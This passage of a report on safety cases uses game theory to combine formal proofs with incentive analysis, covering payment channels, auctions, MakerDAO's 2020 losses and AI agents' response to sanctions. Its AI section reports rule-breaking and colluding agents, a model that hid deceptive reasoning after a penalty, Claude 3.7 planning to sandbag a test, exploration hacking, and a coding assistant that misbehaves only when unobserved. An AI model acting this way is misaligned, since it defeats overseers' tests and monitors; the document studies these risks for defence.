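| Publishes the old balance | Ignores it | £101 | −£98 |
| Publishes the old balance | Proves the fraud | −£600 | £582 |

Brugger, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *CheckMate*, present a tool that tests an honest course of action, such as closing alone, for three properties:

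- **Weak immunity:** a party that follows its strategy never ends up with less than zero, whatever the others do.
- **Collusion resilience:** no group smaller than the whole set of parties can increase its total payoff by deviating together.
- **Practicality:** the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Closing alone has weak immunity, because Alice gets £1 for certain and Bob never loses if he signs fair proposals and proves any fraud. It is also collusion resilient if Bob's strategy is to ignore joint proposals, because Alice then can't do better by deviating. CheckMate allows a different strategy for each property, as long as they all lead to the same honest course. But ignoring a proposal would cost Bob £400, so a self-interested Bob would sign it. Alice therefore expects £2 from a joint closing instead of £1, so closing alone fails practicality.

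Joint closing is practical and collusion resilient, but here it fails weak immunity, because Bob could ignore the proposal and leave Alice's £600 locked up. This failure comes from the simplification. In the full 221-node model, Alice can close alone if Bob doesn't respond, so joint closing passes all three tests. Closing alone still fails practicality, but this puts nobody's money at risk and means only that self-interested parties would choose another course.

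The full model also lets the parties change the channel's balance after they start closing. Rain and colleagues show that both honest courses pass if these updates are impossible. Without such updates, Bob gets £2 whether he signs Alice's proposal or waits for her to close alone, so he loses nothing by ignoring the proposal, and Alice loses nothing by closing alone from the start.

The punishment for fraud works only if Alice has enough to lose. Suppose her true balance is £5 and she publishes an old one that gives her £15. Bob gets a £2 benefit from closing either way, so he would lose £8 overall by ignoring the fraud. Proving it would win him Alice's £5 but cost him the £20 fee, for an overall loss of £13, so he is better off ignoring it. Rain and colleagues conclude that a party should never let the other's balance fall below the fee. The inspector of the refund operator has a similar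 problem, because a sanction deters nobody if whoever must impose it is better off not doing so.

### How CheckMate works

CheckMate represents each possible choice in the game as a variable that is true if the party makes that choice. It then builds a formula that is true when the choices form a complete strategy, lead to the honest course and have the required property. Z3, a general-purpose solver, searches for choices that make the formula true.

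The payoffs can be symbols instead of numbers, so one analysis covers every possible balance and fee. Sometimes the right choice depends on the values of these symbols. For example, a party that gets b from one move and −b from another should choose the first when b is positive and the second when b is negative. CheckMate finds such cases and solves each separately. The closing game has about 16 trillion combinations of strategies, too many to list.

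When a property fails, CheckMate can produce counterexamples, which show who can do the harm and how. It can also calculate the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the values that makes the property hold. For joint closing, it found a less restrictive condition than the earlier proof by hand used. For the refund operator, the weakest precondition for using the gate would be the compliance condition.

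*Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) presents a rewritten version of the tool and tests it on 15 games. The table gives the times for both versions on five of those games, run on the same machine.

| Game | Nodes | Parties | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a channel | 221 | 2 | 9.60 s | 0.34 s |
| Routing a payment | 21,688 | 3 | 242.54 s | 6.83 s |
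| Unlocking a routed payment | 36,113 | 5 | 478.58 s | 10.85 s |
| Tic-tac-toe, without symmetrical duplicates | 58,748 | 2 | 254.87 s | 107.84 s |
| Tic-tac-toe, with duplicates | 549,946 | 2 | Over an hour | Over an hour |

The size of the tree is only a rough guide to the time needed. The tic-tac-toe game without duplicates has less than twice as many nodes as the unlocking game but took ten times as long.

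The unlocking game fails collusion resilience because of the wormhole attack, which researchers already knew about. Suppose a payment goes through three intermediaries, each of which should earn a fee of £1. The outer two can pass the secret that unlocks the payment directly between them, skipping the middle one. Together they collect £3 instead of £2, and the middle one earns nothing for tying up its money. No choice of fees prevents this, so CheckMate returns "false" as the weakest precondition, which means the protocol needs a different structure. Cryptographic proofs had not revealed the attack because they establish what a party can do, and only informal argument covered its reasons for doing it.

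An analyst still has to model the arrangement as a game. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that this takes considerable expertise and that the analysis is only as accurate as the model. CheckMate also handles only games in which every party sees all earlier moves and no move happens by chance. An analyst can put average payoffs at the ends of the game tree, as in the compliance condition above, but modeling a secret bypass or a random inspection requires a different tool.

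### Machine-checked proofs of truthfulness

Some claims about incentives have to cover any number of parties and any values, so no finite tree can represent them. Many of these claims concern truthfulness. For example, in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, you can never do better than to bid your true value. Suppose an item is worth £500 to you. If the best rival bid is £400, a truthful bid gains you £100. A higher bid gains the same, and a bid below £400 gains nothing. If the best rival bid is £600, a truthful bid loses the auction, but winning would leave you £100 worse off.

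In *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) gave the first machine-checked proof that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is truthful. This mechanism can sell many items, and it charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the others. They write the bidder's payoff as a program and compare two runs, one with a truthful report and one with any other report. The mechanism is truthful if the truthful run's payoff is always at least as high.

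Their main proof covers a method that turns any algorithm for choosing an outcome into a mechanism in which truth-telling is best on average, given what others are likely to report, so it applies to every mechanism built this way. The researchers wrote the method as a program annotated with the facts to prove. Software generated the conditions these facts required and proved most of them automatically. The researchers proved the rest with interactive proof assistants, which check each step a person supplies. Chen's insurance theorems also compare an honest declaration with a false one, so they would be natural candidates for machine checking.

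The designer needs expertise to build such a proof, but the participants only have to run a checker. People often strategize even when honesty is their best strategy, and Barthe and colleagues hope that checking the proof will persuade them to stop. In a truthful system that matched psychology students with graduate programmes in Israel, nearly 20% of applicants clearly misrepresented their preferences. Officials in Denver and New Orleans told parents to rank schools in their true order, but few of the parents whom researchers interviewed trusted this advice. A machine-checked certificate would help only if people trusted the checker more than the officials, and Barthe and colleagues did not test whether they would. For a safety case, the proof is strong evidence that honesty is the participants' best strategy, but weaker evidence that they will be honest.

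### Combining games

A guarantee proved for one arrangement can fail if that arrangement depends on another. The model of the closing channel assumes that the miners who add transactions to the blockchain are honest, so Bob can always get his proof of fraud added. But Alice could bribe them to leave it out until the waiting period ends.

In *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025), Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues connect the game between users to the games that determine how transactions spread and which ones miners include. They call a protocol secure in combination if nobody can expect to gain more when the games are connected than when the protocol runs alone. The framework shows that short-sighted miners help protect against bribery, because they include whatever pays most now instead of waiting for a larger bribe. If these miners have 2% of Bitcoin's computing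 power and the waiting period is 144 blocks, or about a day, the chance that none of them adds a block in time is about 5%. Avarikioti and colleagues find that the channel then resists any bribe below 36 times the fee on the transaction under attack.

With a fee of £20, the limit is £720. Alice would not pay that much to steal £100, but she might to steal £1,000. The channel's security therefore depends on how much she could steal, which is irrelevant in the closing game alone. The refund operator's safety case could have a similar gap if it relied on the payment provider always refusing unsigned instructions, without accounting for what the operator might pay the provider to accept them.

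Splitting a game into parts can also speed up the analysis. Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, analyse subgames separately and combine the results. They report that this works for game trees with millions of nodes, far beyond the size at which the 2024 version of CheckMate ran out of time. A change to one subgame also no longer requires reanalysing the whole game. Another reason for the work, according to Bocevska (2025), is that earlier tools struggled with events outside the players' control, such as price changes.

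### The MakerDAO auctions of March 2020

Five years earlier, a sudden change in price had caused millions of dollars of losses at MakerDAO, a lending system run by programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Users locked ether, a cryptocurrency, in "vaults" and borrowed Dai, a currency meant to be worth one dollar. If the ether in a vault became worth too little to secure the loan, the system auctioned it for Dai. The bidders, called keepers, were independent operators of automated trading programs. MakerDAO relied on them to compete so that anyone who bid far below the market price would lose to a keeper who bid slightly more.

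On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost more than half its value. According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), the fall triggered 4,447 auctions for about 1,200 vaults. Meanwhile, heavy traffic delayed transactions and raised their fees. Only about four keepers were active. MakerDAO's own foundation ran one of them, which had technical problems and could not bid for several hours. Another ran out of Dai. The other two bid almost nothing and won many auctions unopposed.

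According to ForkLog, the research company Whiterabbit counted 1,462 such auctions, about a third of the total, in which keepers took ether worth $8.325 million. MakerDAO puts its own shortfall at about 5.4 million Dai. The figures differ because the loss fell on both the system and the vault owners. If a vault held $150 of ether against a debt of 100 Dai, a zero bid left the system with 100 Dai of bad debt and cost the vault's owner the $50 of ether that would have remained after a normal sale. MakerDAO covered most of its shortfall by creating and selling 20,980 new units of MKR, its governance token, which diluted existing holdings.

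MakerDAO's account describes no fault in the auction software, although it leaves open whether the zero bids were a coordinated attack. It also gives no details of any formal verification, so the case is not evidence about any particular proof. It does show that an auction can follow its rules and still sell ether for nothing, even with a valid proof that the highest bidder always wins.

Bidding zero was also a best response. In an auction where bidders can raise their offers, a keeper loses little by opening at zero, because it can bid more if a rival appears and gets the ether free if none does. The failed assumption was that at least two keepers would be able to bid. If each of four keepers were independently out of action 10% of the time, fewer than two would be available only about 0.4% of the time. But the fall in ether's price triggered the auctions, clogged the network and used up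 the keepers' Dai, so the keepers failed together.

A test for weak immunity could have exposed the danger. If the model lets keepers ignore an auction, as they can in practice, the test immediately shows a case in which a vault's owner loses everything. An analysis limited to equilibria between keepers with plenty of Dai would not have revealed any problem. An analyst therefore has to let the parties in the model do nothing, and to check what happens when several of them cannot act.

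MakerDAO changed its auction settings within days. According to DELab's *Coronavirus and blockchains*, longer auctions gave other bidders time to outbid the zero bids. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, found that the old system had worked well most of the time but failed under stress, and that the community seemed to have fixed most of the causes. In September 2020, The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* reported that the vault owners would get no compensation.

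## Whether AI agents respond to incentives as the models predict

Operators and users increasingly act through AI agents, so a safety case may have to predict a model's choices. Suppose the refund operator uses an AI agent to cut its running costs. The gate limits what the refund agent can pay, whatever that agent tries to do, but the cost-cutting agent works outside the gate and could discover that bypassing it saves £5,000 a month. The £20,000 sanction would fall on the operator, so it deters the cost-cutting agent only if that agent gives weight to the operator's possible loss. Models differ a great deal in how they treat such losses.

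### An early argument from incentives

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues set out how a developer could argue that incentives keep an AI system safe. The argument has two prerequisites. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, must be secure. It must also make sense to describe the system as having preferences, which means only that it behaves as if it were maximising its expected utility, a number for how much it favours each outcome. The system should then behave acceptably if

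U(default) > U(unacceptable) × [1 − P(caught)] + U(caught) × P(caught).

Here U(default) is the system's utility if it behaves, U(unacceptable) its utility if it succeeds in doing something unacceptable, and U(caught) its utility if somebody stops it first. P(caught) is the chance of being stopped when it follows its best plan. Solving for that chance gives

P(caught) > [U(unacceptable) − U(default)] / [U(unacceptable) − U(caught)].

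If U(caught) is 0 and U(default) is 1, the break-even chance of being caught is 50% when success is worth 2 to the system and 99.9% when it is worth 1,000. Clymer and colleagues worry about systems that value success very highly, which might want to change the world so dramatically that no realistic reward for good behaviour could compete.

They suggest three ways to improve the odds. Developers could reward good behaviour with something useful for many purposes, such as control of a large server after a few years of work, although the system could also use the server to do harm. They could train the system to maximise a number that they control. The number would be 0.9 by default, rise to at most 1 for a completed task, and fall to 0 if the system is caught misbehaving. The system could then gain at most 0.1 by misbehaving, so any chance of being caught above 10% would deter it. Or developers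 could reward AI "watchdogs" for proving that other systems had misbehaved and penalise them for unfounded accusations. This works only if people can check the accusations and the systems do not collude.

Clymer and colleagues rated incentive arguments as weak to moderate in strength because assumptions about an AI's motives are hard to justify. Their argument was theoretical, but later experiments have tested whether models have stable preferences and whether the prospect of being caught changes their behavior.

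### Stable preferences

There is stronger evidence than one might expect that language models have consistent preferences. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which models chose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more likely to prefer A to C if they preferred A to B and B to C, and their choices between gambles came closer to maximising expected utility. Another study put moral dilemmas to about forty models and found at least one from each major provider that behaved as if it had a fairly stable utility function.

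These were answers to survey questions, and a model's choices can still change with how the problem is described. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each based on one of six standard games. One is the prisoner's dilemma. For example, each of two rivals does better by speeding up work on autonomous weapons, whatever the other does, but if both speed up, both end up worse off than if they had held back. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 47% of these dilemmas and in 61% of all scenarios. Claude 4.5 Opus reached it in 98% of the dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

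When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested option in 91% of the dilemmas. That is not necessarily inconsistent, because a story about weapons involves people whose losses aren't in the payoffs. But adding numerical payoffs to the full story also made the models less cooperative. Across the prisoner's dilemma and a second game, the share of choices that were best for both sides together fell by 10.6 percentage points. A payoff table therefore can't predict what a model will do unless someone has tested that model with the wording it will be given in use. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the wide variation between them matters more than any one score.

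### Fines, audits and persistent offenders

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports the most direct test of deterrence. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to care about cost and delivery times. A regulation required large purchases to come from suppliers certified to an environmental standard, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

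| Model | Firm rule, no fine mentioned | Firm rule, $2,400 fine, detection unlikely | Certification optional, $7,200 fine, audit likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |

An agent that cared only about money would break the rule in the first two columns and buy from a certified supplier in the third. Gemini 3 Flash did roughly the reverse. Certified suppliers were also slower, which may explain some of the choices in the third column, but not why mentioning a small fine lowered compliance in seven of the twelve models. People can respond to fines in the same way. In a well-known study, more parents came late to pick up their children after daycare centres began fining them for it, apparently because they treated the fine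 as a price.

Most of these models obeyed an order that carried no sanction, which is better than the compliance condition predicts. But a manager's permission to ignore the rule, a tight budget, and news of what other firms were doing each caused many violations. In the refund example, the manager who instructs the cost-cutting agent may also be the one who gains from a bypass.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, varied the gains and penalties directly. A trader agent proposed deals and made claims about their risk, and a risk manager agent audited 30% of the proposals. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1. If the trader gains V when a bad deal is approved and loses L when an audit exposes it, lying has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches V / (V + L), ignoring the effort of writing explanations.

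| Gain and penalty | Detection needed to deter lying | Audits failed | Approved deals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1, L = 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| V = 2, L = 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| V = 1, L = 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

Since the chance of detection could not exceed 30%, lying should have been profitable in the first two rows, and unprofitable in the last if audits caught most lies. Yet the results barely changed. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this to the audits, and suggest that a tempted trader may have made more cautious claims to avoid detection. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 mostly ignored the payoffs. In their main experiment, fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the limits even without audits, so the low violation rate is poor evidence of deterrence.

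Sanctions can also fail completely. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Anchor was instructed in its profile to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a penalty. In the 2024 inequality, Anchor's U(caught) was no lower than its U(default), so catching it more often would not have deterred it. The paper concludes that courts, contracts and liability can still act on the organisations that run such agents.

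### Testing Institutional AI

Pierucci and colleagues want to use monitoring, rewards and sanctions to make compliance each agent's best response, because they doubt that values learned in training will hold under pressure. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*. Two firms, each run by a model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. They could collude without communicating if each specialised in one product and left the other to its rival.

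A program looked for this pattern in public market data. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. The design follows the compliance condition, in which the gain is the extra profit from colluding. The researchers ran each version 90 times, using three models alone and in pairs.

| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
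|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Collusion fell in all six combinations of models, which is some of the best evidence that sanctions can change how models act. One likely reason for the contrast with Anchor is that these agents were told to maximise profit, and the fines directly reduced it. A safety case that relies on sanctions therefore has to state the goal the agent was given and how the sanction affects that goal.

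Still, the program imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The agents often changed course only after a punishment, which is too late where one offence does irreversible harm. The firms also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it. A version with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the effect came from the money. The program checked for the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents could have colluded in some other way, undetected by either the program or the researchers.

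### Contracts and mediators

Sanctions are one of several ways to change a game. Cobben and colleagues tested six models on scenarios with an added paragraph that described one of five arrangements. Without that paragraph, the models chose what was best for both sides together 62% of the time on average. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised this by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by 3.

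Contracts made outcomes much worse in one game, Chicken, which resembles two drivers heading straight for each other. Each would rather the other swerved, but the worst outcome is that neither does. Mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and to 26% when the players could exchange messages beforehand. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. That is the best response to what they were told, but it leads to a crash when both sides are told the same thing. The mediator avoids this problem by coordinating its recommendations. However, all five arrangements existed only as text in a prompt, so some of the mediator's success may reflect models' tendency to follow instructions.

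### Rewards in training

Unlike a fine, a training reward changes the model itself. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, which doesn't require the model to expect or fear anything.

They trained a "solver" that writes code or abstains, and an "auditor" that tries to write a test exposing a bug in that code. With fixed rewards, the only equilibrium is mixed, as it was for the refund operator and its inspector, and models that adjust gradually may never settle there. So during training, a controller chose between eight sets of rewards using results on fresh problems. It scored correct code that the auditor accepted at 1, a caught bug at 0.5, and a missed bug at −1.

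After 80 rounds with a small open model, the share of all responses, including abstentions, that contained wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed near 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and when the solver trained alone. On a separate benchmark the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for one of the fixed sets of rewards. Some of the improvement came from answering less often, and on that benchmark the solver solved fewer problems than it did with those fixed rewards. Each method was trained only once. The approach also depends on reliable, easy-to-run tests of whether code works, and no equivalent test exists for whether a shopper's parcel arrived.

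A training penalty can also lead an AI to hide its cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models an AI that faces some tasks it can solve and some it can't, with a monitor that detects 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. After the penalty, the AI works honestly on the solvable tasks and cheats secretly on the others. In this model, a large enough reward for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable eliminates the concealed cheating. A second, independent monitor can help reveal it. For an 80% chance of exposing the problem, an audit needs about 48 cases if the second monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating, and about 175 if it detects 30%.

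*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case that happened in practice. OpenAI penalised a reasoning model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the reasoning but kept behaving the same way.

### A safety case built on a training game

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, build a safety case around the equilibrium of a game played in training. Their hypothetical AI system does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by producing false results. The system is somewhat more capable than its overseers, so they can't reliably reward correct answers directly.

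Instead, two AI players debate. One, Alice, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, assigns a probability to each. They pursue one disputed claim at a time until they reach something simple enough for a human judge, or a model imitating one, to decide. The rewards are meant to make honesty the best strategy for both. The case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
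2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

The equilibrium in the first claim covers each player's whole strategy, not just its moves in a single debate. Scores that have stopped improving don't prove that training has reached this equilibrium, because a model might avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One proposed check is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

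The second claim fails if Alice can win with an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw neither player can find in a reasonable time. It also fails if the judges have systematic biases, since training would teach the players to exploit those biases. A further assumption, called stability, is that small changes in Bob's probabilities do not overturn the final answer. Without stability, the proposed form of debate gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

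For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as the system could make it. If the system makes 10,000 decisions between rounds of retraining and ε is 0.1%, about ten of them could be harmful, so the case fails if ten well-chosen acts of sabotage could cause unacceptable harm. To keep the stakes low, the developers run the research agent in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and then reset everything. The argument does not cover a system that could do irreparable damage with one action. Even for low stakes, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

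### Evaluation as a game

Nearly all the evidence about how models respond to incentives comes from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Even ordinary software can do this. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. In one test, Claude 3.7 planned to answer biology questions incorrectly because a high score would have prevented its deployment. It then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics, and answered correctly.

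Cobben and colleagues looked for such reasoning in a sample from ten models, and found signs that a model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour in only 0.34% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can't detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

Kovařík and colleagues propose modelling the evaluation as a game between the developer and an AI that may be misaligned. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it only if none reveals deliberately insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times. The table shows what happens if the assistant is misaligned and gains nothing from writing secure code. The 1% in the last row is an illustrative figure added to their analysis.

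| What the assistant does | Chance of passing every test | Insecure programs if released |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | 100 |
| Always recognises a test, and misbehaves only in real use | 100% | 10,000 |
| Can't tell tests from real use, and picks its best rate of misbehaviour, 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 |
| Sees an unmistakable sign of real use 1% of the time, and waits for it | 100% | 100 |

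A developer who assumed the first row applied would treat a clean record as near-proof of safety. Running more tests reduces the harm in the third row but makes no difference in the second or fourth.

The formula behind the third row also implies that the assistant's best strategy would be never to misbehave if it valued each secure program at more than 1/1,001 of an insecure one, because it would lose too much by failing a test. Raising U(default) slightly would then prevent misbehavior that detection alone could not. This holds only if the tests look exactly like real use and the developer notices every insecure program. An assistant that could disguise harmful code as an honest mistake would do that instead and pass the tests.

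Tests of deterrence have the same weakness. If the cost-cutting agent never bypasses the gate in 1,000 simulated months, the operator learns little unless the simulation looks real to the agent. Making simulations more realistic is one remedy. Kovařík and colleagues also suggest limiting what a system can encounter in use to the kinds of input it met in testing.

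## Putting the proof and the incentive analysis into one argument

The proof about the refund gate and the analysis of the operator's incentives both bear on how much the shops could lose, so they belong in one safety case. Ciliberto and colleagues supply a structure for the first half. They arrange the premises of their safety theorem in a tree, in which each premise branches into the more specific conditions that support it. Each condition at the ends of the branches carries one or more of four labels:

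- Proof: a mathematical argument establishes the condition from stated premises.
- Assigned responsibility: a named party commits to maintaining it.
- Mitigation: tests, monitoring or independent checks make a failure less likely or less harmful.
- Accepted risk: the parties know that it may fail and go ahead anyway.

For example, the premise that the gate's ledger covers every payment gets two labels. Engineers can prove that the gate records each instruction before sending it, but the tree makes the payment provider responsible for rejecting instructions from anyone other than the gate. If the provider later changes who may give it instructions, engineers can follow the branches up to every contract that relies on the old policy.

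When a condition is assigned to a party, the shops know whom to ask for evidence and who answers for a failure, but the assignment gives them no reason to think that the party will keep its commitment. For example, a hotel that has promised to hold a room gets the same label whether it would earn €10 or €1,000 by breaking the promise.

Ciliberto and colleagues mention two possible remedies: an automatic refund from reserved funds when the gate's instructions and the provider's statements don't match, and deposits or insurance to allocate other losses. They leave the design of these arrangements to further work, but warn that an automatic remedy is itself a tool and so needs the same analysis as any other. They also warn that if a failure cannot be detected from the records, the parties need other evidence to resolve it or must accept the risk.

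### A claim about behaviour

One way to fill this gap is to attach a claim about incentives to every condition that depends on someone's choice. Such claims have no standard form, but the economics of compliance suggests what to include. Here is an example for the refund operator, with illustrative figures.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Party and commitment | The operator sends every refund through the gate |
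| Alternatives | Send refunds straight to the payment service, or open a second payment account |
| Compliance condition | Detection probability × sanction = 0.25 × £34,000 = £8,500, which exceeds the gain of £5,000 |
| Evidence for the gain | Invoices show that reviewers handle 250 claims a month at £20 each |
| Evidence for detection | A public random draw triggers a check in one month out of four, and the inspector found all 20 irregular payments that the shops planted as a test |
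| Evidence for the sanction | A third party holds a £34,000 deposit under signed terms |
| Safety margin | £3,500 a month |
| What would refute the claim | A payment that the gate never signed, or proof that the operator knew the inspection dates |
| What the shops monitor | The volume of claims, the deposit and the record of draws |

Finding 20 out of 20 planted payments shows, with 95% confidence, only that the inspector finds at least 86% of them. The monthly detection probability could therefore be as low as 0.215, which would reduce the expected sanction to about £7,300, still more than the gain. The probability may be even lower for an operator who is trying to hide payments, since planted ones are probably easier to find.

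The margin can be restated as a threshold for each quantity. The condition would break if the deposit fell to £20,000, if the detection probability fell to about 15%, or if the gain rose to £8,500. The gain would reach that level if claims rose from £60,000 to £95,000 a month, as they might after Christmas, so the shops could require a larger deposit before each January.

These figures cover only the first alternative. A second payment account would not show up in the first account's records, so the 25% does not apply to it unless the inspector also looks for other accounts.

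### The whole tree

The refund service's safety case can then combine both kinds of premise. The losses are refunds paid without careful review to people who were owed nothing. The percentages are illustrative monthly chances of failure.

- Expected losses are at most £31,000 a month.
  - If all the technical and behavioural premises hold, losses are at most £10,000. (Proof)
  - The technical premises all hold, except with a probability of 1%.
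    - The gate runs the published program. (Proof and remote attestation; 0.2%)
    - The ledger stays accurate. (Proof for the software, mitigation by comparing backups; 0.5%)
    - The payment service's software pays the exact amount on each instruction. (Mitigation by daily reconciliation; 0.3%)
  - Nobody departs from permitted behaviour, except with a probability of 5%.
    - The operator sends every refund through the gate. (Behavioural claim; 3%)
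    - Reviewers check each claim before approving it. (Behavioural claim, mitigation by planting false claims; 1%)
    - The inspector makes the announced checks and reports the results. (Behavioural claim; 0.5%)
    - The payment provider adds no charges of its own. (Behavioural claim; 0.5%)
  - Losses are at most £100,000 after a technical failure and £400,000 after a departure. (Mitigation by reconciliation, and a monthly limit assigned to the payment provider)
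  - The limit covers the harm that matters to the shops. (Accepted risk: it leaves out customers who go elsewhere after a wrong refusal, and forgeries that fool a careful reviewer)

A technical failure costs less than a departure because an operator following the rules would notice the discrepancy and stop, whereas one avoiding the gate would not want to draw attention to its payments. The account refills from the shops' takings, so a thief could empty it several times before the provider's monthly limit of £400,000 stopped all payments. Without such a limit, the case would have no bound on expected losses.

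### A combined bound

The £31,000 comes from dividing all months into three cases. Let B be the loss ceiling, δ the chance that a technical assumption fails, and q the chance that somebody departs from permitted behaviour.

1. Everything holds. The proof applies, so the loss is at most B.
2. A technical assumption fails while everyone behaves as permitted. This has a probability of at most δ, and the loss is at most L₁.
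3. Somebody departs, whether or not the technology also fails. This has a probability of q, and the loss is at most L₂.

Weighting each loss by its probability, and counting the first case as if it had a probability of 1, gives

E[L] ≤ B + δL₁ + qL₂.

The refund service has B = £10,000, δ = 0.01, L₁ = £100,000, q = 0.05 and L₂ = £400,000. The bound is therefore £10,000 + £1,000 + £20,000 = £31,000, of which £20,000 comes from departures. The formula does not assume that technical failures and departures are independent. Losses can exceed £10,000 only in the second and third cases, so the probability that they do is at most δ + q = 6%.

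The next table shows how much each improvement would be worth if it left the other terms unchanged.

| Change | New bound | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cut δ from 1% to 0.1% with better proofs and tests | £30,100 | £900 |
| Halve L₁ with faster reconciliation | £30,500 | £500 |
| Halve the ceiling to £5,000 | £26,000 | £5,000 |
| Halve L₂ with a lower limit at the payment provider | £21,000 | £10,000 |
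| Cut q to 2% by having the provider refuse unsigned instructions | £19,000 | £12,000 |

Perfect technology would save only £1,000 a month. Cutting q by one percentage point would save £4,000 a month, four times as much as cutting δ by one point. The first term is the most pessimistic, because it assumes that fraudsters take the whole £10,000 every month. If the average loss in a normal month were £500, the bound would be £21,500, and departures would account for 93% of it.

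A deposit does not reduce L₂, because it compensates the shops only after the loss. Subtracting it would be reasonable when calculating the shops' net losses, if the money would reliably reach them.

### Why an equilibrium does not give the value of q

By the compliance condition, the operator is £3,500 a month better off using the gate, so using it is the operator's best response. The model then gives a zero chance of departure, but it would give the same result for a margin of one penny, which is not credible.

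Real decision-makers misjudge their gains, and the analyst may have misjudged them too. Economists often allow for this with a logit rule, in which the chance of the worse choice falls smoothly as the margin m grows:

chance of a departure = 1 / (1 + e^(m/s)).

Here s measures how large the errors tend to be. With s = £1,000, an operator that is exactly indifferent departs half the time. A margin of £1,000 reduces the chance to 27%, the actual margin of £3,500 to 2.9%, and a margin of £5,000 to 0.7%. The 3% in the tree comes from this rule. There is little history for estimating s for AI operators, so the figure remains a judgement. It also leaves out pure accidents, such as an engineer restoring an old configuration that bypasses the gate, because these do not depend on the margin.

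There may also be several equilibria. Suppose that ten operators share an inspector who can investigate one suspicious account a month. An operator that bypasses the gate alone is certain to be investigated, and would lose £34,000 to gain £5,000. If all ten bypass it, each faces a 10% chance of investigation and an expected loss of £3,400, so bypassing pays. Everyone complying and everyone cheating are therefore both equilibria, and once six operators are cheating, a seventh does better by joining them. Checking the compliance condition for a single operator, assuming the others comply, would miss the equilibrium in which everyone cheats. A safety case needs either to show that the condition holds for every number of cheating operators or to include in q the chance that cheating becomes common.

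Collusion is another gap, because an equilibrium only rules out gains from one party changing its choice alone. If the inspector earns £6,000 for reporting a bypass and the operator would lose £34,000, any bribe between those two amounts leaves both better off than a report would. To prevent such a bribe from benefiting both, the inspector's reward for reporting plus the expected penalty for taking a bribe must total at least £34,000. The shops could also assign inspectors at random to make bribes harder to arrange in advance.

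Some motives are missing from the model, such as those of a manager with a bonus for savings or of a cost-cutting AI agent. When an analyst can name such a person or agent, the safety case should include a separate behavioural claim about them. For motives that nobody has thought of, the only option is to add an allowance to q, state its size and justify it.

### When one half changes the other

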